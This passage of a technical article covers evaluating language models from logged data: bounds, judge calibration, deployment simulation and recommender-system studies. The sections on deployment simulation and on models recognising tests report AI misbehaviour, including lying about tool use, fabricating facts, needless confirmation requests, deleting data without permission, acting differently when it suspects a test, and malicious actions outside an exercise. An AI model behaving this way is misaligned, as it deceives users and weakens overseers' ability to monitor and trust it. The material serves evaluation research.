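Khan and colleagues mainly study a different assumption, that similar cases have similar average outcomes. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two requests on some chosen scale. The *Lipschitz* assumption is that their acceptance rates differ by at most L × d(x, x′), where L is a constant that the evaluator chooses. If m̂(x′) is the estimated acceptance rate for a covered request x′, the rate for an uncovered request x must lie between

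$$\max_{x'}\bigl[\hat m(x') - L\,d(x,x')\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{x'}\bigl[\hat m(x') + L\,d(x,x')\bigr],$$

where x′ ranges over the covered requests. The limits 0 and 1 still apply. Uncovered requests never tighten each other's bounds, so the calculation needs only the distances from each uncovered request to the covered ones.

Suppose contract reviews are at a distance of 0.2 from multi-step advice, which has an acceptance rate of 60%, and 0.3 from drafting, which has a rate of 80%. Short questions are too far away to matter. With L = 1, multi-step advice limits the rate for contract reviews to between 40% and 80%, and drafting raises the lower limit to 50%. The value is then between 0.70 and 0.73, a range less than a third as wide as the worst-case range. With L = 2, the rate could be between 20% and 100%, and the value is between 0.67 and 0.75.

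The choice of L therefore matters a great deal, and the old data can only show that a value is too small. If drafting and multi-step advice are 0.25 apart, the 20-point difference between their acceptance rates requires L to be at least 0.8. On a yeast dataset, Khan and colleagues checked whether the fitted outcome model was consistent with each L. The model was always consistent with L = 2 when they used 4,000 data points, but was inconsistent with it in 89% of samples when they used 10,000. Outcomes may also change more sharply among uncovered cases than among covered ones, which no amount of old data can reveal.

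Khan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the decision and asking how smooth the outcomes would have to be to support it. In the legal example, at least 70% of answers are acceptable if L is no more than 0.93. L must be at least 0.8 to fit the old data, so the conclusion has little margin.

Their main experiment used one hour of records, covering 16,628 visits, from the front page of Yahoo! in May 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random. They removed records to imitate an older system that never showed less promising articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click. They used the remaining records to estimate the click rate of rules that did show those articles to some of these visitors. Depending on the rule, between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap.

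A model fitted to predict the missing clicks gave estimates that were too high. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and the reduction was largest where the least data was missing. For larger values of L, the smoothness bounds consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the original random data.

Each visitor in that experiment had only five features, while a text embedding can have thousands. Khan and colleagues warn that most points in such a space may be far apart, which makes the bounds very wide. Other texts, such as the two legal answers that differ only in their deadline, are so close together that only a very large L would be valid.

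The bounds also take a lot of data to estimate accurately. With d features, halving their typical error takes about 2^(d+2) times as much data in the worst case, or 128 times as much for five features. Standard methods for confidence intervals don't apply to these bounds.

A related idea is *interpolation*, which means making estimates for new cases that lie between observed cases, not beyond them. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of severe sepsis, describes a test of whether each case falls inside the region spanned by the comparison cases. Even this weaker form of overlap is hard to achieve with a moderate number of features.

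### Trimming changes the question

*Trimming* removes the cases without overlap and estimates the value for the rest. The legal service would report that 72% of answers are acceptable, excluding contract reviews. This differs from the rate for all requests unless people happen to accept contract reviews at the same rate as everything else. It is the right figure if the service can recognise contract reviews when they arrive and sends them all to a lawyer instead of the assistant.

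Some evaluators also trim cases with large weights, which can change what is being estimated much more. Removing every kind of request with a weight above 5 would exclude multi-step advice. The estimate for the remaining requests, short questions and drafting, is 0.84, but these are only half of the original client requests.

Trimming may leave little data when the inputs are rich text. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of the pooled data that remains is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier divided by the trimming threshold η. If a classifier can tell the domains apart 99% of the time, and the evaluator trims until no weight is above 10 or below 0.1, at most 11% of the data remains. They suggest trying to remove features that only identify the domain, instead of removing cases. This requires knowing which features have no effect on the labels.

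### A benchmark with the same prompts but different answers

Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark isolates a lack of overlap between responses. They started with 5,000 opening prompts in English from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 for which they could calculate all the necessary probabilities. Five configurations answered every prompt:

- the logging model, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt
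- a clone, with the same model and system prompt but a different random seed
- the same model with a system prompt about choosing the response that would most improve the user's life
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- an "unhelpful" configuration, with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-5 scored every answer in place of human raters, and GPT-4.1 nano, which costs about a sixteenth as much, was the judge. The researchers compared 13 estimators across five sample sizes, five proportions of labelled answers and 50 random repetitions, for 16,250 runs in total. The table shows average results for six of the estimators. The error excludes the unhelpful configuration, but the ranking includes it.

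| Estimator | Pairs in the right order | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, uncalibrated judge | 91% | 0.083 |
| Direct, calibrated judge | 94% | 0.026 |
| Self-normalised weights | 38% | 0.160 |
| Stabilised weights | 47% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 79% | 0.057 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 94% | 0.026 |

Scoring new answers mattered more than calibration for the ranking, since even the uncalibrated judge put 91% of pairs in the right order. Calibration mattered more for the estimated values, where it reduced the typical error by about 70%. Without it, the 95% intervals never contained the true value. With every prompt but labels for only 5% of the answers, the calibrated direct estimate ordered 99% of pairs correctly and cost a fourteenth as much as labelling everything.

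The weighted estimates did very badly. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful configuration, so an estimator that always ranked it last and guessed the other pairs would be right 70% of the time. Estimates with stabilised weights were right only 47% of the time, so they apparently failed to identify even the worst configuration reliably.

The method of stabilisation probably explains why their typical error is only 0.025. Landesberg and Narayan replace the raw weights with curves that only rise or only fall as the judge's score increases, then combine these curves to minimise the variance. This makes the weights more equal, and if they were fully equal, every model's estimate would be the logging model's average. That average is close to the true values of the three similar configurations, which are all around 0.75, but it can't show how they rank.

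### Measuring the overlap between responses

To explain the failure, Landesberg and Narayan propose a measure called *target-typicality coverage* (TTC), the share of logged responses that look typical of the new model. There are three steps:

1. Calculate how surprising the new model finds its own responses, as the average negative logarithm of its token probabilities.
2. Find the level of surprise that 90% of those responses stay below.
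3. Calculate the share of logged responses that also stay below this level, using the new model's probabilities.

They advise against relying on logged responses if TTC is below 70%. The table shows TTC and the effective sample size as a percentage of the actual one.

| Configuration | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised weights | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26% | 99% | 80% |
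| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

The clone is identical to the logging model, so every weight should be 1, the raw effective sample size should be 100% and TTC should be 90%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the much lower observed effective sample size to errors in the probabilities. They obtained these by feeding each finished response back into the model through a commercial interface, where differences in how the software splits text into tokens and small rounding errors can add up over a long answer. The weights for the other configurations presumably contain similar errors, in addition to real differences between the models. The researchers say they can't separate the two causes.

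A simulation with exact probabilities suggests that poor overlap alone would be enough to make the weighted estimate inaccurate. For medium and large differences between models, TTC fell from above 80% for 25-token responses to below 1% for 400-token ones. The weighted estimate's error rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the direct estimate's error stayed near 0.01.

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a lower limit on the standard error of a weighted estimate:

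$$\text{standard error} \ge \frac{\alpha\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here α is the share of the new model's responses that count as typical, which is 0.9 by definition, and β is TTC. The term σ is the smallest standard deviation of the labels for any one typical response, and χ² measures how differently the two models distribute their probability among the typical responses.

In this formula, TTC matters less than the 70% rule suggests. For the three configurations other than the clone, α/√β is only 1.3 to 2.1, while the reported loss of precision is a factor of 24 to 61. Most of the loss must therefore come from the χ² term. Of the three, the configuration with the different system prompt had both the highest TTC and the largest loss. The limit is zero if a given response always receives the same label, because σ is then zero.

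A high TTC does not guarantee overlap either. A logged answer may be as predictable as the new model's own answers yet contain advice that the new model would never give. TTC also provides little information about missing prompts. In the legal service, the assistant wrote all the rated answers, so TTC could be near 90% even though contract reviews are missing from the data.

### Why correcting residuals helped OTROPE

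The doubly robust estimates in this benchmark were no better than the calibrated direct ones. One test of OTROPE, the distance-based method of Xiang and colleagues, appears to contradict this, because adding weighted residuals to the judges' estimate reduced the error from 0.256 to 0.071.

Landesberg and Narayan use the trusted labels to calibrate the judge before they calculate either estimate. OTROPE starts from judges without this kind of calibration, so its residuals bring in most of what the labels show about the judges' errors. In Landesberg and Narayan's doubly robust estimator, the "residual" is the difference between two versions of the same calibration curve, not a label minus a prediction. One version is fitted to all the labels, and the other is fitted without the group that contains the response. The two curves are usually close together, so the correction adds little beyond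 noise.

In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the closest equivalent of OTROPE's improvement is therefore the gain from calibration, which reduced the error from 0.083 to 0.026. Both improvements are reductions of about 70%. Much of OTROPE's gain didn't depend on its weights, since averaging the residuals with equal weights reduced the error to 0.105. A direct comparison would require calibrating the judge first and then testing whether distance-weighted residuals reduce the error further.

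Neither study tests what happens when a kind of request is missing from the old data. If the old data contained no contract reviews, for example, OTROPE would use residuals from the nearest other requests, and a calibration curve would use the labels of other answers with the same judge score, so either estimate would be an extrapolation.

### An audit with a few target labels

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking the calibrated judge against 50 to 200 new labels for each model in its new setting. The evaluator subtracts the judge's calibrated predictions from these labels and tests whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator either recalibrates the judge with labels from that setting or declines to report a value.

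In the benchmark, the clone, the larger model and the configuration with the different system prompt all passed. The unhelpful configuration failed, with an average residual of −0.31. That test used labels for a quarter of the answers, but 50 would probably have been enough to detect such a large error, since the standard error would be only 0.07 even if the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.5.

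A similar experiment on programming problems suggests why bad answers cause errors. The logging model's code passed the tests 87% of the time, while deliberately faulty code passed 56%. The calibrated judge overrated the faulty code by 0.28. About 31% of the faulty code's scores fell below the 10th percentile of the logging model's scores, where the calibration curve had few labels to fit. Calibration therefore also needs the judge's scores for the new answers to overlap with its scores for the logged ones.

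Smaller errors are easier to miss. When the legal service calibrates its judge on general chat without separating the kinds of request, the estimate excluding contract reviews is 0.80 instead of 0.72. At the 5% significance level, an audit of 50 randomly chosen answers would detect this error just under half the time, and an audit of 200 would detect it about 96% of the time. Passing a small audit is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

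Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately for ten ranges of the judge's score to catch errors that cancel out in the average, but this requires more labels.

A random audit of 50 client requests would include only about five contract reviews. If lawyers instead rated 50 contract reviews, the evaluator could estimate the reviews' contribution to the overall value to within about ±0.014, compared with the worst-case range of 0.10.

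## Replaying real conversations with the new model

A company that already runs a popular assistant has a record of what its users ask, so it can test a new model on real requests before release. OpenAI does this with *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the rates of misbehaviour OpenAI measured after three releases.

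The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have a language model grade every reply. The share of replies that show the misbehaviour is the forecast.
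5. After release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

Replaying conversations gives a direct estimate, with prompts from earlier traffic and the uncalibrated grader as the outcome model. It uses no weights, so it assumes that users will send the same mix of messages after the release. If the legal service replayed general-chat conversations, the estimate would be 0.86 instead of 0.72, even with a perfect grader.

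Step 5 tests the forecast but not the grader. If the grader misses some kind of lie, it misses it both before and after release, so the two rates can agree even though both are too low.

The replay also covers only one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each opening come from the old model, and a new model might have led the conversation elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. OpenAI simulates users in its tests on mental health and self-harm, so those conversations develop in response to the model's replies. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI explains that these simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

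### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, the coding product and conversations with attached files, among others, so its rates apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about having used a tool.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

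The table shows some of them as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
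| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation anticipated that lying about tools would triple, but its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. They scored better in 11 categories and worse in 9. The median error, calculated from the published rates, was a factor of about 1.5 for both approaches.

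Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where behaviour changed most. It beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours simulation, because the old rate is necessarily off by at least that factor in the first group. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, either.

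Simulation was more useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. The researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so errors that affect both alike cancel out. Their main baseline was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

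Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremism, because no model failed any of the test prompts. Without those three cases, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10, a much smaller difference.

The researchers also used Challenging Prompts to forecast the rates themselves, by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.006.

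The automated audit has detected one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The detection was made in retrospect, but the audit would have found the behaviour before release. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers calculated that this rules out any new misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming the audit never misses one that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The single retrospective detection of calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption.

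### Changed conversations and an imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users' messages have changed or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4) for the actual rate in use. Then

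$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the error from old openings, since both of its rates use the same model and simulation. The second is the error from the simulation, since both of its rates come from GPT-5.4's own traffic. The forecast can be exactly right by luck if the two errors cancel, for example when old openings halve the rate and the simulation doubles it.

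Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this difference.

The small error from old openings is encouraging for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the error would be small in a new domain. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same product only months apart, so their users probably asked for similar things. Even in that product, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although updates to the standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using only the most recent conversations.

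OpenAI used the method again in the system card for GPT-5.5, estimating rates of disallowed content on traffic resembling real use. By the release of GPT-5.6 in July, however, the simulation had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes. Replaying GPT-5.5's own traffic still gave estimates that were off by a median factor of 1.5. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 therefore remain the main blind test. Outsiders can't repeat it because the conversations are private.

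### Simulating tools for coding agents

An agent's next action depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead use a second language model to simulate the response to each tool call.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. The simulator had four sources of information:

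- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could receive the same response
- a copy of the code from the time of the task, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

Another model measured realism by comparing the real ending of each task with the simulated one and guessing which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% when it had all four sources. If the two were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%. In OpenAI's later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 42% and 42.6%, so the comparison model could sometimes detect the simulation. The original conversation is also less helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is when an accurate simulation matters most.

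A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when employees used GPT-5.6 Sol.

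OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the same procedure on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, this 53% reduction has a 95% interval of about 30% to 69%. OpenAI cautions that these results concern internal use and don't directly measure safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ from those of its employees.

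### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with real users. Replayed conversations should reduce this bias, because real users wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test and searched the model's written reasoning for two signs of suspicion.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
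|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The copy mostly recognised purpose-built tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply says that tool errors and unexpected changes to files also make models mention tests, even in real use, and suggests that this is why such remarks were rarer in the replay.

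The match was much worse for GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks. Its reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Suspicion is therefore a less likely explanation for Astra's better result, but Astra may have had suspicions it didn't write down. OpenAI also reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, and that this reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. Since the graders rely on the reasoning, they may miss more of Astra's suspicions and misbehaviour.

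A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias an estimate in either direction. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which language models simulated every tool. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were simulated, the measured rate would be higher than the rate in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was concerned that measured rates could be too low. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned, so Apollo did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was well aligned.

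### WildChat and a real gap between domains

The closest test of a real domain change uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers shared their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT.

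On average, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. If a forecast violation rate of 0.5% were off by a factor of 2.44, the true rate would be about 0.2% or 1.2%. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models and graders were the same in both replays, so most of the extra error probably comes from the conversations. An extra error this small is encouraging, given that WildChat is two to three years old. But WildChat and ChatGPT are both general chat services. A legal service differs from them in subject and in what its users want, so its extra error could easily be larger.

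Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. In their results, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories they associate with agents, such as lying about tools and fabricating facts, than for the rest. Since only 5% of all forecasts missed by more than a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for much of that difference. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

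Outside evaluators face a further obstacle because they usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

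Public conversations may be more useful for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four laboratories and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This could mean that everyday chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both scores may mainly reflect ordinary failings such as making things up. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

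### Estimating rare behaviour

If a misbehaviour occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, the number of replies n times the failure rate p must be about 3, so with 100,000 replies p must be at least 3 in 100,000. If the grader finds no cases in 100,000 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million replays.

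Williams and colleagues suggest lowering this limit by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for it. Suppose 1 in every 100,000 replies contains a violation, and a filter can mark the 1% of conversations that contain 90% of the violations. A random sample of 100,000 would contain one violation on average. If the evaluator instead draws 50,000 marked and 50,000 unmarked conversations, the marked half should contain about 45 violations. Marked conversations make up 1% of real traffic, so they contribute 0.01 × 45/50,000, or 0.9 violations per 100,000, to the overall rate, with a standard error of about 0.13.

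The remaining tenth of the violations will probably not appear. If the filter is worse than the evaluator thinks, oversampling can hide a problem. If 50,000 unmarked conversations contain no violations, the rate among unmarked conversations could still be up to 6 in 100,000. That is twice the upper bound from a random sample of 100,000 conversations with no violations.

To measure rare bad replies, an evaluator can also make them more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and use importance weights to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt with 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model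 would usually contain no harmful answer.

For example, suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 10% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time. Of 500 samples from it, about 50 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.01%. Most large weights fall on harmless answers, which add nothing to the sum. The unsafe version still has to resemble the original closely, because the estimate would become unstable again if the weights on harmful answers varied widely.

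This technique gives the risk for one prompt at a time. To estimate the rate in a whole deployment, the evaluator would need to average over representative prompts, and that average could still leave out a failure that only very unusual prompts provoke.

### A domain with no past traffic

The legal service has a file of client questions but no conversations between clients and the assistant. It can replay the questions as opening messages, but not the follow-ups in which a client might correct a misunderstanding or reveal that a deadline has already passed. Clients may also write differently to an assistant than to the staff.

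An evaluator without even a file of questions has to borrow conversations from another service. If the evaluator knows the expected mix of requests, they can weight the graded replies by kind of request, as with old ratings. But if nobody in the borrowed conversations asks for a contract review, the replay won't show how the assistant handles one. The evaluator could write such requests by hand, but would then lose the main advantage of replay, which is that real users chose the words.

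The same problem can arise when a new product's users are familiar but its abilities are new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. OpenAI concludes that tests are most useful when they match real tasks in length as well as in kind, which conversations with earlier models may not do.

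A small pilot can provide the first real conversations, but even if 1,000 of them contained no serious violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

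## Lessons from recommender systems

Companies that recommend news, clothes or adverts have long used records from an old system to estimate how well a new one would perform. Unlike most evaluators of language models, they can soon check the estimate in an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new system. In the studies below, both systems served the same kinds of user in the same weeks, so the results are good evidence about a change of system but not about a move to a new domain.

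### Recorded probabilities and random traffic

In a recommender, the displayed item corresponds to the model's response, and a click is usually the label. The response weight depends on the old system's probability of showing that item, so careful teams record this probability when the system chooses the item. Reconstructing it later is risky. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* uses reconstructed probabilities and acknowledges that they can bias its weighted estimates. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, recomputed probabilities made a model look different from its clone.

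Language-model teams can copy this practice with little effort. Besides the token probabilities, they need to record the model version, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Halving the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, raises the first probability to 69%. Without a record of the temperature, the ratio between the old and new models' probabilities is wrong at every such token, and these errors multiply over the whole response. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, so its log contains no examples of the answers a different model would give instead.

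Recorded probabilities are useful only if the old system had some chance of making the choices the new one would make, so recommender teams make some choices at random. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. In its largest campaign, about a tenth of the recommendations were random. Visitors clicked on 0.35% of these and on 0.50% of the recommendations from a learning algorithm, so the random traffic reduced the campaign's clicks by about 3%.

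A company with an AI assistant could similarly choose at random among a few approved models or system prompts for a small share of requests. A bad answer to a legal question does more harm than a bad shirt recommendation, so every option would have to pass a safety check first.

### The replay method at Yahoo!

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, worked with the Yahoo! front page, which had about 20 articles available at any moment. For some visitors, the site chose the main article at random and recorded whether they clicked. The *replay method* goes through this log one visit at a time:

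1. Find out which article the new system would show this visitor.
2. If it is the article the visitor actually saw, keep the record.
3. Otherwise, discard the record.
4. Divide the clicks in the remaining records by the number of those records.

With K articles, the random choice matches the new system's choice with probability 1/K, whoever the visitor is. The records where the two match therefore look like a random sample of the new system's own visits. Discarding the rest would leave about 2 million of Yahoo!'s 40 million records.

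Li and colleagues used the random log to estimate the click rates of a system that was serving other visitors during the same ten days in November 2009. The estimates were very close to the live rates, both for individual articles and for each day's total.

The researchers also tested systems that keep learning from clicks. Unrecorded business rules, such as forcing an article onto the page, changed the live click rates by a factor that varied from day to day, so the researchers checked only whether the ratio of offline to live click rates was the same for different systems. The line relating one system's daily ratios to another's had a slope of 1.019 for two simple systems, and 1.113 for a simple system and a more personalised one. If the second line passes through the origin, the offline method favoured one system by about 11%. In a separate test, the best of three algorithms beat the worst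 by only 10%, so an 11% discrepancy could reverse a ranking of close competitors.

*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) describes another problem for learning systems, called *time acceleration*. News articles lose their appeal within hours or days, and a system that sees only 1 visit in 20 has far fewer chances to learn about an article before that happens. The problem doesn't arise for a language model that stays fixed during the evaluation.

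Unlike OpenAI's deployment simulation, Yahoo!'s replay method needs no grader, because the visitor's reaction is already in the log. The method keeps only the records where the new model makes the same choice as the logged one, so it doesn't work for long answers, which two models almost never write identically. It would work for a choice among four system prompts, where about a quarter of the randomised records would match.

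### Offline estimates and live experiments at Criteo

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compares offline estimates with 39 live A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo. Criteo's system chooses a ranked list of products, and there are about 860 billion ways to choose and order 6 products out of 100. The importance weights therefore vary enormously, as they do for long responses.

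The company wanted to detect changes of about 1% in clicks. In one test, the researchers looked for a limit at which to clip the weights. The variance was low enough only with a limit below about 100, but guaranteeing a small bias required a limit above 10²³.

Self-normalising the clipped weights reduces the bias but can still mislead. In an example from the paper, 10% of visitors are registered customers, who bring in 10 units of reward each, and the rest bring in 1. A new system raises the figure for registered customers to 12, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the new system treats registered customers very differently from the old one, so clipping removes 30% of their weight and none of the other visitors' weight. The self-normalised estimate is

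$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} = 1.8,$$

and the improvement looks like a loss. Normalising within each group and then combining the groups by their shares gives the correct 2.1. The same change would help in the legal service, where clipping at 5 raised the estimate from 0.72 to 0.76. Normalising within each kind of request brings it back to 0.72.

Gilotte and colleagues tried this with groups of visits that had similar predicted click rates. They also tried normalising separately for each visit, by sampling lists from the new system to estimate how much weight the clipping removed. The table shows the results with weights clipped at 100.

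| Weights | Correlation with live results | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped only | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Self-normalised | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Self-normalised within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Self-normalised for each visit | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

With only 39 tests, these figures are uncertain, and the intervals for the last two correlations overlap. Even the best method was wrong about nearly half of the improvements it predicted. Gilotte and colleagues consider this tolerable because a false alarm only leads to one unnecessary live test, while a missed improvement is lost for good. For a legal assistant, a false alarm is worse than a missed improvement, since clients would receive the bad advice during the live test. An estimator this accurate could help to choose which assistants to test next, but it couldn't justify a release.

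### The Open Bandit Dataset

ZOZOTOWN, unlike Criteo, released its records, about 26 million of them, as the Open Bandit Dataset. For seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned each recommendation to either a learning algorithm or a system that picked items at random. Because both systems ran live, researchers can estimate one system's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the actual rate.

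The table shows typical errors, in clicks per 1,000 recommendations, when Saito and colleagues estimated the random system's click rate from the learning algorithm's log. The true rates were 3.5 for all items and 5.1 for men's items. The first row, calculated from the published click rates, is the error from assuming that both systems have the same rate.

| Estimator | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 records | Men's items, 10,000 records | Men's items, 300,000 records |
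|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
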